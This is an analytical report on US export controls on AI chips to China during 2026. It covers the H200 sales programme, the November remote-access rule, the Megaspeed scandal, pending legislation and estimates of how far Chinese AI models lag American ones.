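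A BIS spokesperson told The New York Times that the bureau carefully reviews the security risks of every application. The spokesperson cited $324 million in fines the previous year and more than 90 new enforcement staff, according to 聯合新聞網's *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑*, a Chinese-language account of the investigation. The Insider's *NYT* reports that Nvidia said the sales support American jobs. After Mast released the data, Nvidia added that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Fines and extra staff can deter violations but don't explain how New Matrix passed the review.

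### Why did so few chips arrive?

By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s, but none had received any. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had shipped. Nvidia also needed permission from Beijing, which was reluctant to give it.

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The officials wanted the companies to use mainly Chinese chips for inference. They were considering allowing around 200,000 H200s in total, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

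H200s began reaching China in larger numbers in August, under import permits that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing still required each company to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland. James puts those allowances at up to 100,000 chips each, compared with 75,000 in the committee's data, but the difference matters little because Beijing let in far fewer than either figure.

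By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter the mainland, two people told Reuters. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and other small batches had arrived through intermediaries, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

The shortage raised prices inside China. At the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for a module of eight chips. The two prices aren't directly comparable because a server contains other expensive parts, but buyers were willing to pay a large premium.

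### What do Nvidia's sales figures show?

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200, and Nvidia didn't give a separate figure for the H200, as Financial Express (2026) points out. If every dollar had come from H200s at the planned price of about $27,000, the sales would represent:

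$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Even if that revenue matched the latest quarter's $107.6 billion, those sales came to less than $1.1 billion. Nvidia therefore sold fewer than about 130,000 H200s to China over the two quarters. This figure excludes any sales by AMD.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's reported sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not record a sale until the customer takes the chips, or the two anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile. Nvidia called its shipments "limited". Its accounts are better evidence of how many chips Chinese companies bought. If the stockpile is real, it indicates how many more could arrive quickly.

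The sales also brought the U.S. government little money. A 25% share of $2.4 billion is $600 million, less than a tenth of what sales up to the volume limit might have raised.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Nvidia had also left them out of its sales forecast. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's restrictions may have made further shipments pointless. Nvidia may also have wanted to reduce its political risk, since the announcement came days after Jensen Huang left as chief executive and while Congress was examining the company's business in China. Nvidia said it had stopped despite having U.S. approvals, so the halt doesn't show that BIS had changed its aim.

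### What can we learn when Beijing limits purchases?

The H200 programme was a better test of the dependence argument than the H20 was, because Nvidia offered a chip that Chinese suppliers couldn't match at a price that Chinese internet companies considered attractive. Beijing accepted a small number for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese suppliers. This is nearly the opposite of what supporters of the dependence argument wanted, because Chinese developers get help with their hardest work while Huawei keeps customers who need large numbers of chips to run their models.

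Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia. Besides paying high prices for H200s, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules. Supporters of keeping China dependent on American chips can fairly say that Chinese companies would buy far more of them if their government allowed it, and that this demand may have pushed Beijing into admitting some H200s. But the graphics cards also keep developers on Nvidia's software, and Nvidia could sell them without the January rule.

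The programme is much weaker evidence of what H200s would do for Chinese AI. A company with 10,000 of them would need almost ten months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, and most of the chips arrived only after July. Even 130,000 H200s would add only about 15% to the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year. The H200 will probably be a minor reason for any rapid improvement in Chinese models in 2027, and slower improvement wouldn't show that selling China 880,000 chips would have been harmless.

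Kessler could truthfully tell Congress that few H200s had reached China, but that was largely because of a limit that Beijing set and can lift. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, China would gain about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei is expected to produce in 2026.

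## Did the November 2026 rule on remote access change the aim?

The November 2026 rule comes closer to slowing China than anything else the second Trump administration has done on chips. It makes it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad in large numbers. But the government kept the January rule that lets Nvidia apply to sell H200s to those companies, so it didn't adopt slowing China as its general aim. Different officials drove the two rules, which explains the tension between them better than any single aim does.

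### Renting what they couldn't buy

From October 2023, the licence requirement covered Chinese companies abroad, but BIS did not say whether it covered chips that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced American chips, well beyond what the size of their economies would suggest, as companies there built data centres to serve China.

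A developer in Shenzhen could send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on the chips there and download the weights. No chip entered China, but the developer got the same model it would have got by owning the chips. It could also rent Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, which it had no realistic chance of importing legally.

### Was the gap deliberate?

There is a reasonable case for leaving such a gap open on purpose, because renting chips to Chinese companies is a better way to keep them dependent on American technology than selling them chips. A company that rents Nvidia's chips keeps its developers on CUDA and has less need to order from Huawei. If relations get worse, the cloud operator can cut the company off the same day, whereas chips already in China keep running. The operator also knows who its customers are and how much computing power they use, which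 American officials struggle to find out about chips in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group describes a possible future policy in which Trump would steer Chinese renters towards the big American cloud companies.

Officials knew that the export controls did not cover remote access. BIS had advised companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

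But officials can know about a gap without wanting it. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over this kind of renting. It would have had no reason to support that bill if it wanted Chinese companies to rent American chips. BIS therefore seems more likely to have left the gap open because it thought it lacked the authority to close it than as a deliberate trade-off, though some officials may have been glad to leave it open.

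BIS now says that some of the renting was illegal all along. On its new reading, the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and BIS has told companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals "significant but contestable". These assertions are poor evidence of what BIS intended in 2023, since it had three years to tell the companies building data centres in Malaysia about the requirement.

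### What the rule requires

BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to access by companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre can let Chinese customers use up to 757 H200s without its suppliers needing a licence. The limit is 222 for Nvidia's faster B300, which the National Law Review puts at about 54,000 TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

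The limit is very tight for training. Running at 40% of their top speed, 757 H200s would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. The limit is looser for inference, because it applies to each data centre, or group of data centres that work as one, rather than to each Chinese customer. A Chinese company could rent 752 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres, provided those centres had no other Chinese customers. It couldn't easily combine the chips for one training run, but each site could run 94 copies of a model the size of DeepSeek's V4, at eight chips a copy.

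The requirement also covers chips a data centre already has. If a Thai operator bought chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence. Operators that were already doing this have until mid-February to get one. Sellers must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide that evidence, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the Chinese customers unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

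BIS made three other main changes:

- Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the seller reports to BIS each month.
- Foundries and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer falls outside the controls. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that it will also disrupt designers from friendly countries, notably Israel.
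- BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

| Feature | Aim it fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licence above 12 million TPP | Slow | Restricts rented compute for training, but sets no level that Chinese models must stay below |
| Exemption for recommender systems | Shape | Allows a commercial use that BIS considers less dangerous |
| Case-by-case review | Shape | Lets officials choose between users and uses |
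| Licences for five countries | Any of the three | Makes smuggling harder |
| Exemption for American-owned recipients in those countries | Shape | Favours American cloud companies |
| Tighter foundry checks | Slow, or keep China dependent | Hinders Chinese companies that design rivals to Nvidia's chips |
| Repeal of the Diffusion Rule | None for China | Removes quotas on other countries that BIS never enforced |

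The repeal of the control on model weights is slight evidence against the view that the U.S. aims for an absolute cap. A government determined to keep China from gaining a certain capability would want to control the weights of models that have it, as well as the chips for training them. But BIS had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the control on weights, so the repeal changed little.

### "Undermine the ability"

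*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses "Super Intelligence" wherever the agency's earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's term. The rule's "advanced SI models" are therefore ordinary advanced AI models, and the phrase doesn't mean that BIS is trying to keep China from building AI far better than people at everything.

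BIS wrote that the new restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train such models on American chips. In January it had said that China's computing capabilities shouldn't exceed those of the United States, but the November sentence contains no such comparison or ceiling. A Chinese company that finishes its model a year late, or with difficulty on Huawei's chips, has had its ability undermined. The most natural reading is therefore that the rule aims to slow Chinese AI development. BIS used similar language in December 2024, when it said it wanted to impair the production of advanced chips.

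The restriction applies to every company headquartered in China, but BIS justifies it by citing military and intelligence uses, such as weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS also combined broad coverage with a narrow justification in 2022.

Elsewhere in the document, BIS makes the stronger claim that the rule "prevents" the use of chips at a level of computing power that could train or run advanced models. The rule would be a cap if BIS refused every application, but BIS promised to review them case by case. If it had wanted to prevent Chinese companies from training advanced models on rented chips, it would have chosen a presumption of denial, which it already applied to most sales of such chips to China.

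BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products to users, because it thinks they don't pose the same threat. To qualify, a system must do nothing except rank, filter or suggest things, so one that generates new content doesn't count. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but it would need a licence to train a chatbot on those chips. Raimondo made a similar distinction in 2023 when she said Nvidia should sell China chips for commercial uses but not for frontier training.

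The exemption is hard to police. The seller has to report the arrangement to BIS, but the report doesn't show how the chips are being used.

### Selling H200s while restricting their rental

Suppose Alibaba wants to use 10,000 H200s. Under the January rule, BIS reviews a sale to China case by case but presumes denial if Alibaba would own the chips in Malaysia. Under the November rule, BIS also decides case by case whether Alibaba can rent them from a large Malaysian cloud company. Before then, it appeared that nobody needed a licence for this. The new rule doesn't stop Alibaba from renting the chips in Virginia, because chips in an American data centre haven't been exported.

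An application to send chips to China gets no stricter a review than one to rent them out in Malaysia, even though Washington has the least control over chips inside China. That is odd if the aim is to slow China. It is just as odd if the aim is to make China dependent, because rented chips are the easiest to take away.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent offered a way to reconcile the two rules. On 20 November he said no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed and that remote access "has been curtailed", the Associated Press reported. On this account, Chinese companies may have the previous generation of chips but not the newest, and renting had let them get round that restriction. That would fit a relative cap, but BIS set the rental limit by total computing power rather than by chip generation, so a data centre needs a licence to rent Chinese customers 758 of the older H200s. An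 application to rent them Blackwells gets a case-by-case review, while an application to sell Blackwells to China still faces a presumption of denial.

The two rules make more sense as parts of a cap on China's total compute, which would have to limit every source of chips. In January BIS limited how many H200s China could buy, but Chinese companies could still rent as many chips as they could pay for. The November rule lets BIS limit rentals too. BIS set a total for sales but has not set one for the rented computing power it will license, so whether this amounts to a cap depends on how many applications it approves.

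### Treasury writes a Commerce rule

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House staff who coordinate foreign and defence policy. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called this distancing from the rule unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. BIS still issued the rule in the name of its head, Jeffrey Kessler, who had defended H200 sales and reportedly pressed his staff to approve them faster.

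Bessent's part in this is surprising, because in 2025 he called the H20 a negotiating chip. But he had begun to favour tighter controls before the November rule. On 22 October he proposed unusually broad restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, which Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, took as a sign that Trump's deal-making with China would run into limits. He may have changed his mind about AI, or he may always have thought the H20 was too weak to matter.

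The government's aim may therefore not have changed in November. The Commerce officials who ran the H200 programme may still want what they wanted in January, but they lost an argument with the Treasury and the National Security Council. If Commerce regains control, it could approve most applications without changing the rule.

The rule may also be open to challenge in court. The law firm WilmerHale doubts that existing law lets BIS regulate a foreign company's rental service, rather than the chips used to provide it, particularly since BIS had been asking Congress for that power.

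### What Megaspeed has to do with it

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and provides computing power to Chinese customers. American officials suspect it also diverted chips to China. The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China* cites a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive.

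Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He said Nvidia stopped selling to the company after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Nvidia and the Justice Department are both investigating.

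If Megaspeed only rented out chips in Southeast Asia, it was using the remote access gap that BIS has now narrowed. Sending chips to Shanghai, as alleged, would have broken rules that already existed, and the new licences for Malaysia and Singapore are more relevant to that than the remote access rule.

The case became a political crisis because of Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after admitting to a relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Some American officials suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. The FBI assessed that the available intelligence didn't establish that she was a Chinese agent, and China denies it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Economic Adviser Admits NVIDIA Chips May Have Reached Wrong Hands*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Trump lobbied Nvidia's board directly,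 and that it reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably hastened the rule, but the idea came earlier. The administration was preparing such a rule by the end of August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*, before the press first reported the intelligence suspicions on 29 October.

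The dispute over when to punish Megaspeed is better evidence about aims. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the U.S. Trade Representative had for months supported putting the company on the Entity List, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a confrontation with China. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, denied that anyone had delayed the listing on purpose. Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on 23 November.

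If Trump's explanation is right, Commerce left a suspected smuggler off the list for the sake of relations with Beijing. That would show only that Lutnick was willing to tolerate Megaspeed's Chinese customers having the chips, not that he wanted them to have them.

### The summit in Shenzhen

BIS released the rule days before Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen. American officials had offered in 2025 to loosen chip controls in return for rare earth magnets, and they may have wanted something new to bargain with. Or they may have thought the rule was worth some damage to the talks.

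Later events favour the first explanation. The rule took effect as planned, Bessent defended it after he returned from Asia with Trump, and Commerce listed Megaspeed three days later. But officials can still bargain with the rule by approving more licences when they want something from Beijing. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

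China's state media presented the rule as part of a long campaign. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said Washington was using the Huang affair as a pretext for controls it had wanted for years. They are right that the wish for tighter controls came first, but Washington was not united, since Bessent and Lutnick disagreed.

The newspaper's analysts also predicted that the restrictions would make Chinese companies move to domestic chips faster, which is what supporters of the dependence argument fear. But one of them, Xiang Ligang, admitted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time", and blamed the cost of large training clusters. His admission is more credible than the prediction because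 a state newspaper has good reason to play down the effect of American controls.

### Hassett's reassurance

On 29 November Hassett told CNN that the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the latest chips had reached "bad hands", directly or through data centres. He also promised closer scrutiny of sales of next-generation chips. But he played down the harm, saying the current chips would soon be out of date. He said that losing some older ones would be "a short-term closing of a big advantage the US has".

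Hassett measured the damage by how much the American lead shrinks and for how long, which is the measure that matters for a relative cap. It would not reassure someone who wanted an absolute cap, because a Blackwell will be able to do the same calculations in 2028 as it does today. Trump drew the same line that day. When reporters asked whether China should have Blackwells, he said, "No, they shouldn't have."

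### What Congress may add

Members of both parties want to write tighter controls into law before the end of the year. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leaders to agree to put three bills into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it hadn't yet voted on the final version of this one. Two other bills are also relevant, one of which Kasanmascheff (2026) describes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

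| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | What it would do | Aim it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access | Relative cap, or slow |
| Chip Security Act | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | Require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them | Any of the three |
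| Match Act | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | Further restrict chipmaking tools for China | Slow |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House but isn't law | Give Commerce clear power to require licences for remote access | Slow |
| GAIN AI Act | Dropped from last year's defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it | Give American companies first claim on AI chips | Relative cap, or help for American buyers |

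Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, summed up the three bills as no chips or chipmaking equipment for China and a tag on every chip that leaves the United States. That overstates the AI OVERWATCH Act, which bans only Blackwell and later chips, so BIS could keep licensing H200s. The ban's 18-month term also makes it look more like a relative cap than a permanent barrier. Nvidia is already selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so if Congress let the ban lapse, China would get a chance to buy Blackwells only after American companies had moved to better chips.

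An earlier House version of the bill would have required Commerce to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and Congress could then have blocked a sale by passing a joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January, the same month that BIS opened the way for H200 sales. A president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would rarely have stopped a sale that Trump wanted, but officials would have had to defend each large licence before granting it.

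The Chip Security Act would help with any of the three aims, since officials can't cap, slow or shape the use of chips they have lost track of. Nvidia and other chip companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. On 30 November, with the bill close to passing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can locate chips for government audits.

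Democrats will control both chambers from January. Michael McCaul, a retiring Republican who favours strict controls, expects the new Congress to tighten them with support from both parties. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators could ask him why Commerce was approving H200 sales while other departments were trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

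## Have the controls capped, slowed or reshaped Chinese AI?

No one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without export controls. Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month and AI companies everywhere changed their plans. Over the same period, Washington restricted chipmaking tools and memory as well as chips, smugglers found new routes, Chinese companies learned to rent chips abroad, and Beijing pushed them to buy from Huawei.

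Chinese labs are also short of money and people. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do. DeepSeek would probably trail Anthropic even if it could buy every chip it wanted, so the controls can't explain the whole gap between Chinese and American AI.

### Is there a ceiling?

China's total compute is still growing, so the controls haven't capped it. Chinese companies legally imported about a million cut-down Nvidia chips in 2024, according to chip historian Chris Miller in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). This year Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips. Older chips keep running, so each year's supply adds to the total.

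The size of the American advantage is much less certain. Rhodium Group puts it at six or seven times China's compute in 2027, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use. 80,000 Hours puts it at 16 times. The Syrian news agency SANA reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts it at about 40 times for data centres and 31 times for AI chips.

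The disagreement is probably partly about which chips to count. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Excluding both would widen a sixfold gap to about 11-fold, which is still far from 40-fold. At 13-fold annual growth, under the earlier formula, a sixfold gap means a lag of about eight months and a 40-fold gap about 17 months.

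By all of these estimates, China's computing capabilities don't exceed America's, which is the standard BIS set in January 2026. But this is weak evidence that the controls work as a relative cap, since American companies are richer and would probably have had more compute without the controls.

The controls have clearly not capped the absolute capability of Chinese AI, unless the cap is higher than anything Chinese developers have reached so far. The best Chinese model with public weights is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. It scores 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and no publicly available American model had reached that level before September 2026 (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).

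In June, Elon Musk predicted that in early 2027 a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Tang was right by the index Raschka uses. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi in October, and Kimi scores higher on that index than the June version of Fable.

Kimi is also a problem for Raimondo's hope of keeping China from training frontier models. On its release day, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If a frontier model is one of the best few in the world, a Chinese company had one that day. But Moonshot rents its training compute, mostly from overseas providers, and BIS had not yet clearly restricted rentals. Kimi therefore shows that the controls left a way to train a frontier model,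 but not that tighter controls would also have failed.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, evaluated a DeepSeek model in May 2026. A discussion of the result on the programmers' forum Hacker News is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. Some of CAISI's tests are private. One commenter thought DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests and that the model did worse on unfamiliar ones. The commenter also gave a less charitable reading, that the U.S. government had found American models best on tests only it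 could run. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat its private tests.

Raschka finds a much shorter lag. He counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as a given model to when that model's developer published its weights. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December.

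Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports the underlying figure, a 2.7% lead for Anthropic's best model in March 2026.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | A DeepSeek model and American models, partly on private tests, May 2026 | About 8 months |
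| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to score as high | 64 days on release, 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | Scores of the top models, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The 2.7% gap in scores can't be compared directly with the eight-month lag, because a difference of a few per cent can correspond to several months. Kimi's 337 is about 8% below the 368 of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading American model in December, and Raschka puts Kimi three months behind. According to Epoch AI, an eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models on its index, where top models score around 150, corresponds to about four months. Percentages from different indexes aren't comparable either. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% in October "the lowest on record", though Stanford's figure for March was lower.

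The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with private questions but by only four to six months on public ones. Most leading Chinese models have open weights, so this probably explains much of the difference between CAISI's and Raschka's findings. Old tests can also make two models look equal, because a test can't show which model is better once both score near the top. When SemiAnalysis scored models relative to the best result of their era, set at 100, DeepSeek's V3 got 94.1 and GPT-4o got 95.5.

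The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day between a lab's releases, which is why Kimi went from 64 days behind to 93 without getting any worse. If a lab releases a model every six months and is always 64 days behind on release day, it is about eight months behind just before its next release and about five months behind on average. Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases, while Raschka's figure measures the lag only on release day.

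Together, the measurements suggest that Chinese models trailed by roughly four to eight months for most of 2026, and by less on public tests just after a strong release.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls?

The evidence of slowing is strongest for chipmaking, because we can compare China's progress in advanced chips with its progress in older kinds, for which the tools were mostly unrestricted. Miller argues that without American pressure on the Netherlands, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and would probably have bought many more. He thinks it could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. That is speculative, but China's record in older chips makes it plausible. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Chinese capacity in those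 chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half the world total. In advanced AI chips, Huawei's output this year will be only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The tool controls probably explain a good part of this contrast, though advanced chips are also harder to make.

Miller concluded in July 2025 that the controls had "not seriously slowed" improvements in the quality of Chinese models. 4o4 AI, a site that summarises Nathan Lambert's predictions for open models, quotes him as surprised that the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their developers had. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

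Rented chips and distillation help explain Lambert's surprise. Renting gave Chinese labs more compute than a count of the chips in China would suggest, and distillation let them benefit from the compute American labs had used. The controls may therefore have affected models less than chipmaking because Chinese developers could get around them, not because compute matters little.

Chinese executives have said for years that they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Lau's statement is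 stronger evidence than a founder's complaint, because a founder might blame Washington for his own company's failings, while Tencent has little to gain from telling investors that its models will be late.

Chinese companies probably find it harder to run models at scale than to train one good model. Miller notes that DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing R1 in early 2025, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. But he also cites media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle. State-owned firms had filled data centres with chips and then run them badly. This mismanagement may have caused some of DeepSeek's shortage.

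### Delays in late 2026

Signs of a larger slowdown appeared in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until mid-2027.

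Only part of this is due to chips. BIS's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, too late to explain why a model due that month was behind schedule. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American labs' defences against distillation. Those defences have also slowed Moonshot, which has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. The remote-access rule matters more for 2027, because it could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter or later. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot has also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

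Reuters also confirmed a CNBC report that Moonshot is now trying to rent more compute in Europe. This will help only to a limited extent, because the November rule covers European data centres too.

If a lab that is 64 days behind on release day starts publishing once a year instead of twice, its average lag rises from about five months to about eight, close to the estimate of up to nine months in Tom's Hardware. The calculation may understate the lag of a lab with less compute, because it assumes the lab is no further behind on release day. It may also overstate China's lag, because it assumes no Chinese rival publishes a better model in between. Bloomberg Intelligence also expects the gap to widen in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China AI performance gap with US likely to widen*.

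Companies that build products on existing models may hardly notice the controls. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few of these companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need very powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

### What has changed about Chinese AI?

Chinese companies now buy a much larger share of their AI chips at home. The bank UBS estimates that Chinese chipmakers supplied 40% of China's AI processors in 2025 and could supply nearly 90% in 2028, Hindustan Times reports. Huawei alone had a fifth of the market in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. Beijing is partly responsible for the shift, since it has kept out most of the H200s that Washington approved.

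Developers are also designing models around the chips they can get. MiniMax's M4 is designed for Chinese chips, and Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on processors from its subsidiary T-Head. Zhipu built GLM-5.4, released in November, on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large, which would save a great deal of computing power if users find the same.

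The biggest change may be in how Chinese companies release their models. Most of the leading companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. A shortage of chips gives the companies a reason to do this, because customers who run a model on their own hardware don't need the developer's chips. Customers who fear losing access to American services also have a reason to want such models.

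In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to test whether American policy pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it. For five weeks on either side of each event, they compared each week's forks with those in the week before the event, and compared projects related to language models with other projects.

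After the events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group associated with China, or about one extra copy a week for every seven projects. They rose by 0.012 in the group associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the rules that restricted chips.

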